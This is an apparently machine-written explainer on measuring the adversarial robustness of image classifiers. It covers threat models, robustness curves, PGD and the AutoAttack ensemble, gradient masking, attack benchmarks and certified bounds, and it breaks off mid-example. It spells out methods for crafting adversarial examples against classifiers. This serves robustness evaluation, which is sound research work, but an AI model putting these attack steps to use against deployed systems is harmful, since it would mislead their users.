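# Measuring and comparing the adversarial robustness of standard and adversarially trained image classifiers

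## What is a robustness profile?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep its output correct when someone deliberately alters the input to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, which are programs that assign an image to one of a fixed list of classes and are now almost always neural networks. In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a deep network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Such an altered image is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. The network labels the original "panda" but gives a different label to a copy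 that looks identical to the human eye.

The size of the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel an image depends on the image, how change is measured, and how the model was trained. A robustness profile records this variation with a curve for each of several measures of change. Each curve shows how the share of correctly classified images falls as the permitted change grows, and the profile also breaks the curves down by image and by class.

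### The classifier and the attacker

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, stores each image as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier computes one score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. Adding a change δ to an image x with true class y produces an adversarial example, x + δ, if the classifier predicts a class other than y for x + δ and δ is so small that a person would still call the picture y.

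Nobody can compute that last condition, so researchers replace it with a threat model: a statement of what the attacker knows, how to measure δ, and how large δ may be. On knowledge, the usual assumption is the pessimistic one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, which describes a public leaderboard of robust models, assume a "white-box" attacker who knows the model completely. (A "black-box" attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs.)

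A norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 counts how many values changed. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each of the 3,072 values by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move only one value by half its range, or move every value equally by a little over two steps.

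Croce and colleagues take their budgets from earlier work, where they were chosen so that no permitted change should alter the true label. They acknowledge that robustness to small ℓp changes is necessary but not sufficient. A slight rotation of a photograph doesn't stop a person from recognizing its subject, but it can be a very large change in all four norms.

### Standard and adversarial training

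Training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the network scores the true class poorly. Standard training minimises the average loss over unmodified images:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Nothing in this objective refers to the images close to x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside it:

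min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training seeks the weights that minimise the average loss when every image has first undergone the worst change within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. In practice, the algorithm searches for a damaging δ for each image in a batch, then updates the weights on the damaged images as if they were ordinary data. (TRADES, a later variant, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for predictions that change under perturbation.) The search seldom finds the true worst case, so, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, and one has to measure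 its robustness after training.

### The minimal perturbation

The natural measure of robustness for one image x is the minimal perturbation, which is the size r(x) of the smallest δ that makes the model misclassify x + δ, where x + δ must still be a valid image with every value between 0 and 1. This definition does not depend on the method for finding δ, so it corresponds to an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited computing time.

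For a linear classifier, one can calculate the distance to the decision boundary by hand. Suppose an image has two input values, the classifier's weights are (3, 4), and the image's score is 1, where a positive score means the correct class and a negative score the wrong one. For now, we ignore the limits of 0 and 1 on the input values. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to lower the score by 1. Under ℓ∞, the best attack lowers both inputs by the same amount ε. This lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the distance is 1/7. Under ℓ2, the best attack moves directly against the weight vector, whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5. A step of length t lowers the score by 5t, so the distance is 1/5, reached with δ = (−0.12, −0.16). Under ℓ1, the best attack changes only the input with the larger weight, and the distance is 1/4.

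*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the general rule that the distance to the decision boundary is the absolute score divided by a norm of the weights. This norm is the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞, their Euclidean length for ℓ2, and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1. At that distance the score is zero and the classes tie, and any step beyond it flips the prediction.

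The ℓ∞ case also shows why tiny changes to an image can matter so much. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of size 1, changing each input by 8/255 can shift the score by about 96. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because of their linear nature. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard disagreed in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), and blamed classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. They also found that a linear classifier tolerates random noise larger than the minimal perturbation by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so a classifier can withstand heavy random noise and still fail on a chosen change too faint to notice.

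### From distances to a curve

An image withstands every perturbation up to size ε exactly when its minimal perturbation is larger than ε. Robust accuracy at ε, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, is therefore

ρ(ε) = share of images with r(x) > ε = 1 − F(ε)

where F(ε) is the share of images with r(x) ≤ ε, the cumulative distribution function of the minimal perturbations. Plotted against ε, ρ is the robustness curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it this way. Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed robustness curves in 2019, plotted the error instead, so their curves are F itself and rise where the others fall.

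Suppose a model meets five images whose minimal perturbations, in ℓ∞ and in units of 1/255, are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10. (The numbers are invented, and the 0 belongs to an image that the model gets wrong before anyone touches it.) The curve is a staircase that drops by one fifth at each distance:

| ε, in units of 1/255 | Images still correct | Robust accuracy, misclassified image counted as 0 | Robust accuracy, misclassified image left out |
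|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 1 | 4 | 80% | 100% |
| 1 to just under 3 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 to just under 6 | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| 6 to just under 10 | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 and above | 0 | 0% | 0% |

At the common budget of 8/255, this model's robust accuracy is 20%. The area under the curve in the third column is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 4, which is also the mean of the five distances. The area equals the mean distance for any such curve. Tjeng and colleagues list two alternative measures of robustness, the mean minimal perturbation (the area under the curve) and the accuracy at a fixed budget (the curve's height at that budget).

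The last two columns differ only in how they treat the image that was misclassified before any perturbation. Counting it as distance zero starts the curve at the model's ordinary accuracy, here 80%. Leaving it out divides that curve by the ordinary accuracy, so every model's curve starts at 100%. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A classifies 90% of images correctly and 54% robustly at some ε, while model B classifies 70% correctly and 49% robustly. A leads by 54% to 49% under the first convention, but B leads by 70% to 60% under the second.

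Göpfert and colleagues also define a "margin curve", which ignores true labels and measures how far each image lies from any change in the model's prediction. Fawzi and colleagues also measure robustness without true labels, and they mention the awkward consequence that a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. Assigning misclassified images a distance of zero makes that classifier's curve on CIFAR-10 a flat line at 10%, which seems a fairer description. Robust accuracy as usually reported also counts misclassified images as having zero distance, and comparisons between papers are misleading when one of them excludes those images without saying so.

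Measured curves for real networks look much like the staircase, but with many more steps. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked small convolutional networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The network with standard training had a robust accuracy of 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 1% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. The adversarially trained network had 62%, 32% and 8% at the same budgets. So 39% of the images had distances between 1/255 and 4/255 on the standard network, and about 1% had larger distances, compared with 32% on the adversarially trained network.

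### Why one norm is not enough

For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4), every image's ℓ2 distance is 7/5 of its ℓ∞ distance, so the two curves differ only by a stretch along the distance axis, and one curve would be enough. With a curved boundary, the ratio can vary between images, so the curves can have different shapes. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabola, each at ℓ2 distance 1 from it. The ℓ2 curve for these points changes in a single jump, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves change in several steps because the points' distances in those norms differ.

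A change's ℓ∞ size is never larger than its ℓ2 size, and its ℓ2 size is never larger than its ℓ1 size, so robustness at some ε in ℓ∞ guarantees robustness at the same ε in the other two norms. This guarantee is weak because the same ε allows much smaller changes in ℓ2 and ℓ1 than in ℓ∞. Robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞ guarantees robustness only at 8/255 in ℓ2, which is about 0.03, or roughly a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget, so a model's ℓ2 curve has to be measured separately.

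A robustness profile also breaks down the results by image and class, because even a full set of curves doesn't show which images fail. Two models can have the same five distances in the table but for different images, or one model's failures at small perturbations can all be on images of cats.

### Bounds in place of exact values

So far we have treated r(x) as known, but for a large network it is not, because there are too many cases to check. Many image networks are built from ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. If we fix which units are on, the network is linear, and finding the nearest misclassified point is about as easy as in the example above. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and the nearest misclassified point could produce any of them. Verifying robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Towards Fast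 Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) also shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ1 distance.

These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be easier. A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within ε or proves that none exists. Running it repeatedly, and halving the interval containing r(x) each time, gives r(x) to any desired precision. Tjeng and colleagues used such a program to check every test image for one classifier of handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They found that 4.38% had an adversarial example and proved that the rest had none. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) applied verification to adversarial training, also on handwritten digits, and concluded that on small networks the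 training had increased robustness to future attacks as well as current ones.

Exact methods have since become able to handle more networks, but not the ones that people most want to measure. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test on convolutional networks trained specifically to make proofs possible. The winning verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and left between 1.3% and 14.3% of the images undecided on the four CIFAR-10 networks. Each query covered a single ε, so a full curve would need many queries per image. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers, classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 correctly, and were tested at a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

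In practice, researchers bound r(x) from above and below. If an attack finds a misclassified image at distance 0.7, the minimal perturbation is at most 0.7, and if a certificate rules out any change of prediction within 0.2 of a correctly classified image, it is more than 0.2. Over a whole test set, attack distances give a curve that lies on or above the true one, and certified radii give a curve on or below it. Croce and colleagues report only the curve from attacks, on the grounds that certificates often understate robustness by a wide margin, especially for models not trained with certification in mind, and that attacks usually come much closer to the true value.

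Most published results are single points on such a curve, at budgets that RobustBench has made standard: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98, 20 and 30 robust models on those three leaderboards, and another 38 for the hundred-class CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ classified 93.6% of unmodified images correctly and 75.28% under attack, or about 80% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Its true robust accuracy at 8/255 can be lower than 75.28% but not higher, because other attacks might fool it on more images.

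## How do attacks estimate robustness, and when do they overestimate it?

Given a classifier and an image that it labels correctly, an attack searches for a small change that makes the classifier err. If the attack finds one, anyone can verify it by running the classifier on the altered image. A failed search doesn't prove that the classifier is robust on that image, because the search may have missed a change that works. Robust accuracy measured by attack is the share of images on which the search failed, so it is too high whenever the search missed such a change. Better attacks have cut some published robust accuracies by tens of percentage points, and a few to zero.

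### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the loss. Where training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, an attack holds them fixed, computes how the loss changes with each of the image's values, and adjusts the image to raise it. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, does this once, moving every value by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for both training and testing, takes many smaller steps:

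xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The search starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. Each step computes the gradient at the current point and moves every value up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then clips each value to stay within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient, rescaled to a standard length, and the projection shortens the total change to ε if it is longer.

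The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) gives an image a score of 1. Lowering either input lowers the score, so every PGD step lowers both. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, each input is down by 0.04 after one step, 0.08 after two and 0.1 after three, because the projection reduces the third total from 0.12 to 0.1. The final score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the attack fails. With ε = 0.15, a fourth step brings the score to −0.05 and the attack succeeds. Both results are correct, since the image's true distance from the decision boundary is 1/7, or about 0.143.

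PGD is reliable for a linear classifier because the gradient of the classifier's score is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, and PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss even though a misclassified point lies elsewhere within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many maxima that were far apart, but the loss at these maxima was nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD does. They acknowledged, however, that isolated, much higher maxima could exist, and that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example.

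### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. They built two new versions of PGD and combined them with two existing attacks of different kinds to form AutoAttack. It runs with the same settings on every model, so a researcher cannot weaken it by choosing the settings badly. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to rank models.

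Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move, and can halve the step at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss (here, cross-entropy), or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at that checkpoint. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which steadies the early, large steps. On 32 of 43 models, APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six versions of PGD.

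Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class, and PGD can fail on this loss at any step size. Suppose the logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is the true one. Multiplying all three by 1,000 changes no prediction, but the probability of the second class becomes roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The probability of the true class then rounds to one and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, so PGD can't use the gradient to choose a direction.

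**APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss.** This attack uses the same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits:

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 the loss is −1/2, and multiplying the logits by 1,000 doesn't change it. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which aims at one wrong class t at a time and tries the nine with the highest logits. The numerator becomes z_y − z_t, and the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits replaces z₍₃₎ in the denominator. On the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, this variant found more adversarial examples than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12 percentage points.

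*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which searches for the nearest misclassified point instead of the highest loss within a budget. At each step, FAB treats the network as linear around the current point. For every wrong class, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between that class's logit and the correct class's logit by a norm of the difference between their gradients. This formula is exact for a linear classifier. FAB then picks the closest boundary and projects both the current point and the original image onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, pushed slightly further to cross the boundary. Including the original image's projection keeps the search from drifting away from that image. Whenever the new point is misclassified,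 FAB records its distance, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original, and continues from there. A short search along the line between the best point and the original then reduces the distance further. AutoAttack runs FAB against nine target classes.

***Square Attack*** (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the network's scores for each class but not its gradients. Under ℓ∞, it starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering each colour channel by ε. It then picks a square at a random position and resets the change inside it to +ε or −ε, chosen at random for each channel. If this shrinks the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, the attack keeps the new square. Otherwise it discards the square and tries another. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, for the same reason that APGD shortens its steps. AutoAttack allows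 5,000 tries per image.

AutoAttack runs the attacks in this order, each only on the images that withstood the earlier ones. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the other model, its estimate was 0.03 points higher than that of the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts of PGD.

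The four attacks can disagree enormously about the same network. These are robust accuracies for four CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255:

| Network | Unmodified images | Published robust accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
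| Network whose cross-entropy gradients vanish | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Network with "k-winners-take-all" units | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Network that AutoAttack defeated on every image | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

For the first network, the conjecture about PGD holds up fairly well, since years of better attacks lowered the robustness estimate by only three points. In each of the other rows, at least one attack would have badly overestimated robustness on its own. On the third network, FAB failed on every image, while Square, which uses no information about the network's internals, succeeded on most of them. Across all the models, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks. The largest gaps for the others were 89 points for APGD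 with cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients, occurs when misleading gradients cause an attack to overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein found that the second network in the table looked robust because rounding had made almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient exactly zero. PGD began to work when they divided the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction, and therefore every true distance, unchanged.

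Masking can take other forms. The third network keeps only the largest activations in each layer. A small change to the image can abruptly alter which ones it keeps, so the gradient is a poor guide to how the network behaves a short distance away. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, also describes "imbalanced gradients", in which one term of the loss dominates and pushes the attack in a poor direction. It reports that an attack that handles the terms separately beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Masking can also be unintentional, as with some settings of TRADES.

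Several symptoms should make a researcher suspicious:

- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images. Since it could turn any image into any other, it should always succeed unless the classifier gives every image the same label.
- A gradient-free attack such as Square does much better than attacks that use gradients.
- The result changes sharply with the loss function or the scale of the logits.
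- Very large steps work better than moderate ones. The models on which ordinary PGD beat APGD were mostly ones where a step of 2ε worked best, which Croce and Hein put down to masking.

But a small lead for Square is weak evidence. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Square matched or beat the other three attacks on all nine models in the study, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, where it led by about two points. An attack can also show none of these symptoms and still miss the nearest adversarial examples.

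The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. If a defence adds randomness, the gradient from a single pass may point in a useless direction, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. AutoAttack then lowered the robust accuracy of one randomised defence from a published 52.8% to 26.3%. Talluri reports that the robustness of diffusion-based purification, which uses a generative model to clean up an image before classifying it, collapsed when attackers computed the gradient correctly through the whole cleaning process and sampled enough of its random outcomes. The same review describes an earlier case in which Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single conference in 2018 by working around their obfuscated gradients.

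How well an adaptive attack works depends on the skill and effort of its designer, who is often the person proposing the defence. Croce and Hein observed that even papers trying to follow published evaluation guidelines had overestimated robustness, so they wanted a test without settings to tune. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack. A fixed attack makes it possible to compare many models on equal terms, but someone who knows the attack in advance can build a network that defeats it without being robust. A new kind of defence that does well against AutoAttack therefore still needs to be tested with attacks designed to break it.

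Much of AutoAttack is unnecessary for ordinary adversarially trained networks. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched its components on and off for four CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images. On one robust model under ℓ∞, APGD with cross-entropy defeated 28.6% of the images, and adding targeted APGD raised this to 32.2%. Adding FAB and Square defeated no more images but increased the average number of forward and backward passes through the network from 1,440 to 6,683 per image. On the three models without obfuscated gradients, FAB and Square never added more than 0.2 percentage points. Random starting points and averaging over random transformations also made little difference.

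The fourth model used k-winners-take-all units. FAB still added nothing, but Square raised the share of defeated images by about 10 points, from 75.6% to 86.5% in one configuration. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and using the full ensemble only when one suspects obfuscation. But Square's success is one of the best signs of obfuscation, so without it one might miss the reason to run the full ensemble. The results also cover only CIFAR-10, and Square did best of the four attacks on MNIST. Running Square on a subset of the images would be a sensible compromise.

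### From one budget to a whole curve

PGD, APGD and Square are fixed-budget attacks, which take ε as an input and search for a misclassified image within that distance of the original. A success at 8/255 shows that the minimal perturbation is at most 8/255, but usually not how much smaller it is, because these attacks tend to use the whole budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change almost every value by the full ε. Drawing a robustness curve with such an attack requires running it again for each ε or searching for the smallest ε at which it succeeds on each image.

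A minimum-norm attack such as FAB searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel each image and returns the size of the change it finds, the attack distance. A single run gives the entire curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, which lies on or above the true curve.

Extending a search can lower the measured curve but never raise it, provided the software keeps its best result. If the best distance so far for an image is 5, it stays at 5 unless further queries find a closer adversarial example. The same holds for adding another attack and keeping the smaller of the two distances. Many implementations, however, return the last point they visited, even when an earlier adversarial example was closer. The guarantee also doesn't cover a new run with more steps. APGD places its checkpoints according to the total number of steps, so a run of 1,000 steps follows a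 different path from a run of 100 and could do worse on a particular image.

### Measuring the attacks

Every attack gives an upper bound on robustness, so the lowest curve of accuracy against perturbation size is the best estimate. One can therefore judge an attack by how close it comes to the lowest known curve. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient-based attacks in this way. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 queries per image. For fixed-budget attacks, it added a search for the smallest successful ε, so that every attack returned a distance.

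For each image x, they took the smallest distance that any attack in the pool A had found:

d*(x) = min over a in A of d_a(x)

The curve for these distances is what Scionis and colleagues later called the attack frontier. No single attack need produce it, because different attacks may do best on different images. The next quantity is the area under an attack's robustness curve, or AUREC, measured up to ε_min, the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero:

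AUREC_a = ∫ ρ_a(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_min

A stronger attack has a smaller area. To compare results across models with different accuracies and distances, Cinà and colleagues rescaled the area into a score that they called local optimality. Scionis and colleagues call the same score the Attack Optimality Index:

AOI_a = ( ρ(0) · ε_min − AUREC_a ) / ( ρ(0) · ε_min − AUREC_* )

In this formula, ρ(0) is the accuracy on unmodified images and AUREC_* is the area under the frontier. The product ρ(0) · ε_min is the area under the curve for an attack that never succeeds within ε_min. The index is therefore 0 for such an attack and 1 for one that matches the frontier throughout. Averaging the index over models gives a global score.

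Suppose two attacks meet five images and find these distances, again in units of 1/255 and invented for illustration:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | AUREC | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 4.2 | 0.95 |
| Attack B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Frontier | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 4.0 | 1 |

The frontier reaches zero at ε_min = 10, and accuracy on unmodified images is 0.8, so an attack that never succeeded would leave an area of 0.8 × 10 = 8. Attack A's index is (8 − 4.2) / (8 − 4) = 0.95. Its distance of 12 for the last image counts as 10 because the area is measured only up to ε_min. Using both attacks gives an index of 1, which neither reaches alone.

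One unusually robust image can raise an attack's index by widening the scale, even if the attack's errors on the other images stay the same. If both attacks had found a distance of 40 for the fifth image, ε_min would be 40, and attack A's index would rise to 0.99 even though its error on the third image would be unchanged. Small differences between high indices can therefore correspond to noticeable differences in robust accuracy at a particular budget.

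No attack in AttackBench reached a global score of 100%. On CIFAR-10, targeted APGD came first in ℓ∞ with 97.6%, while plain PGD scored 93.2%. σ-zero led in ℓ0 with 98.4%, PDPGD led in ℓ1 with 93.2%, and DDN and APGD tied for first in ℓ2 with 92.9%. FAB did not make the top five in any norm. Nearly all the leading attacks normalised the gradient or used a linear projection of it, so the gradient's size did not determine the step length. None of the first-placed attacks used a fixed step size.

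The differences between implementations of the same attack were just as large. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, but a version in another library scored about 26%. The second version restarted five times by default instead of once, so it ran out of queries before it had explored smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, one library's APGD scored 97%, while the original code scored 39.1%. The library used the DLR loss by default, and the original code used cross-entropy. Reporting that a model "withstood APGD" is therefore not very informative without naming the software, loss and query limit. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, including one that crashed an attack when some images were still correctly classified after its first step.

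### Ensembles built for the whole curve

Because different attacks work best on different images, Scionis and colleagues asked which combination of attacks comes closest to the frontier for a given number of queries. They used seven minimum-norm methods, including APGDmin, their adaptation of APGD, which shrinks its perturbation budget after each success and expands it after each failure to approach the boundary in a single run. They also included targeted runs and, where possible, random restarts, with at most 1,000 queries per run.

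They divided 30 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models into 17 for building the ensembles and 13 for testing them, and attacked 1,000 images per model. The building procedure started with no attacks. At each stage, it calculated how much the average index on the 17 models would rise per additional query for each possible run, then gave more queries to the run with the largest rise per query. It recorded the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller one, so its curve can never be higher than the smaller one's. The mix of attacks varied by norm. In ℓ0, σ-zero received 8,500 of the 12,000 queries, while in ℓ∞, APGDmin received 7,500 and PDPGD received most of the rest.

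The attack ensembles were chosen using 17 models but worked about as well on 13 held-out models, where the average index was always within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the 17. As the number of queries increased from 4,000 to 12,000, the held-out average rose from 97.83% to 98.94% in ℓ1, from 98.83% to 99.56% in ℓ2, and from 99.29% to 99.57% in ℓ∞. The small gain in ℓ∞ suggests that the attacks in the pool could find few further adversarial examples in that norm, which is unsurprising because researchers have studied it most.

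The comparison with AutoAttack depends on whether one looks at the whole curve or a single budget. These are the results for the 13 held-out models:

| Norm | Index at least as high as AutoAttack's: 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Robust accuracy at the reference ε, 12,000 queries: at least as low as AutoAttack's | Average difference at the reference ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
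| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles' largest improvement over AutoAttack at a reference budget was on an ImageNet model in ℓ2, where the largest ensemble reduced robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack keeps a small lead at its reference budget, of at most 0.9 points on any held-out model. This is the one setting that exactly matches AutoAttack's design, whereas the ensembles target the whole range of budgets.

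AutoAttack's index is also an approximation. The attack doesn't return minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where a robustness curve flattens as it falls, a straight line between two points lies above it, which makes AutoAttack's area slightly too large and its index too low. In ℓ2, the ensembles' average lead in the index is about 2.4 percentage points, and they also lead at the reference budget, which involves no interpolation. In ℓ∞, their average lead in the index is about a third of a percentage point, and interpolation could account for some of it.

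On cost, the comparison favours AutoAttack for a single budget and the ensembles for a curve. AutoAttack needed at most about 7,000 queries per image on the held-out models at a reference budget, and far fewer on weak models, where most images fall to the first attack. But it has to run again for every further budget, while the ensembles' 12,000 queries cover them all. (Scionis and colleagues also use the ensembles to rank defences by a "Defense Optimality Index".)

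An index of 99.57% means that an ensemble came close to the best result from these seven methods and their variants, not necessarily to the true curve, which is unknown. The frontier also excludes AutoAttack, which could in principle beat it at some budgets. AutoAttack itself misses some adversarial examples. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an ℓ∞ attack that temporarily allows changes larger than ε and then clips them back to the permitted size, which can help it escape a local maximum. It found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 robust models, with about one thirty-eighth of the forward passes and one sixteenth of the backward passes. At least some of RobustBench's AutoAttack figures therefore overestimate robustness.

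The pool also contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks. If a network masks its gradients, all seven may fail together, and the frontier will then be too high without the index revealing the error. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not faithfully evaluate such defences, and they suggest adding black-box attacks. These would fit into the same framework because the frontier requires only a distance for each image, but the unit used to measure an attack's computation would first have to be generalised.

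## What can certificates prove about a classifier?

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an image, up to a stated size, alters the classifier's prediction. The largest size for which a method can prove this is the image's certified radius. For a correctly classified image, this radius is a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Attacks cannot provide this bound because they may miss changes that alter the prediction, whereas the proof covers every change within the radius.

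A certificate proves that a model's prediction is stable, not that it is correct. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certificates, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a valid certificate for the wrong label. Certified accuracy at a budget ε therefore counts only the images that the model classifies correctly and for which the method proves stability up to ε.

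A certification method is sound if it never certifies an image that has an adversarial example within the radius. A complete verifier also settles every case, given enough time, but most fast methods are sound but incomplete. When an incomplete method fails to certify an image, the image may be vulnerable, or the method may be too imprecise to prove it robust.

### Bound propagation and splitting

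One way to get a certificate is to work out which outputs the network can produce when the attacker may make any change within the budget. Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs, whose score is positive when the prediction is correct:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = 0.25 − h₁ − h₂

For the image (0.5, 0.5), both units output zero and the score is 0.25. Suppose the attacker may change each input by up to 0.1.

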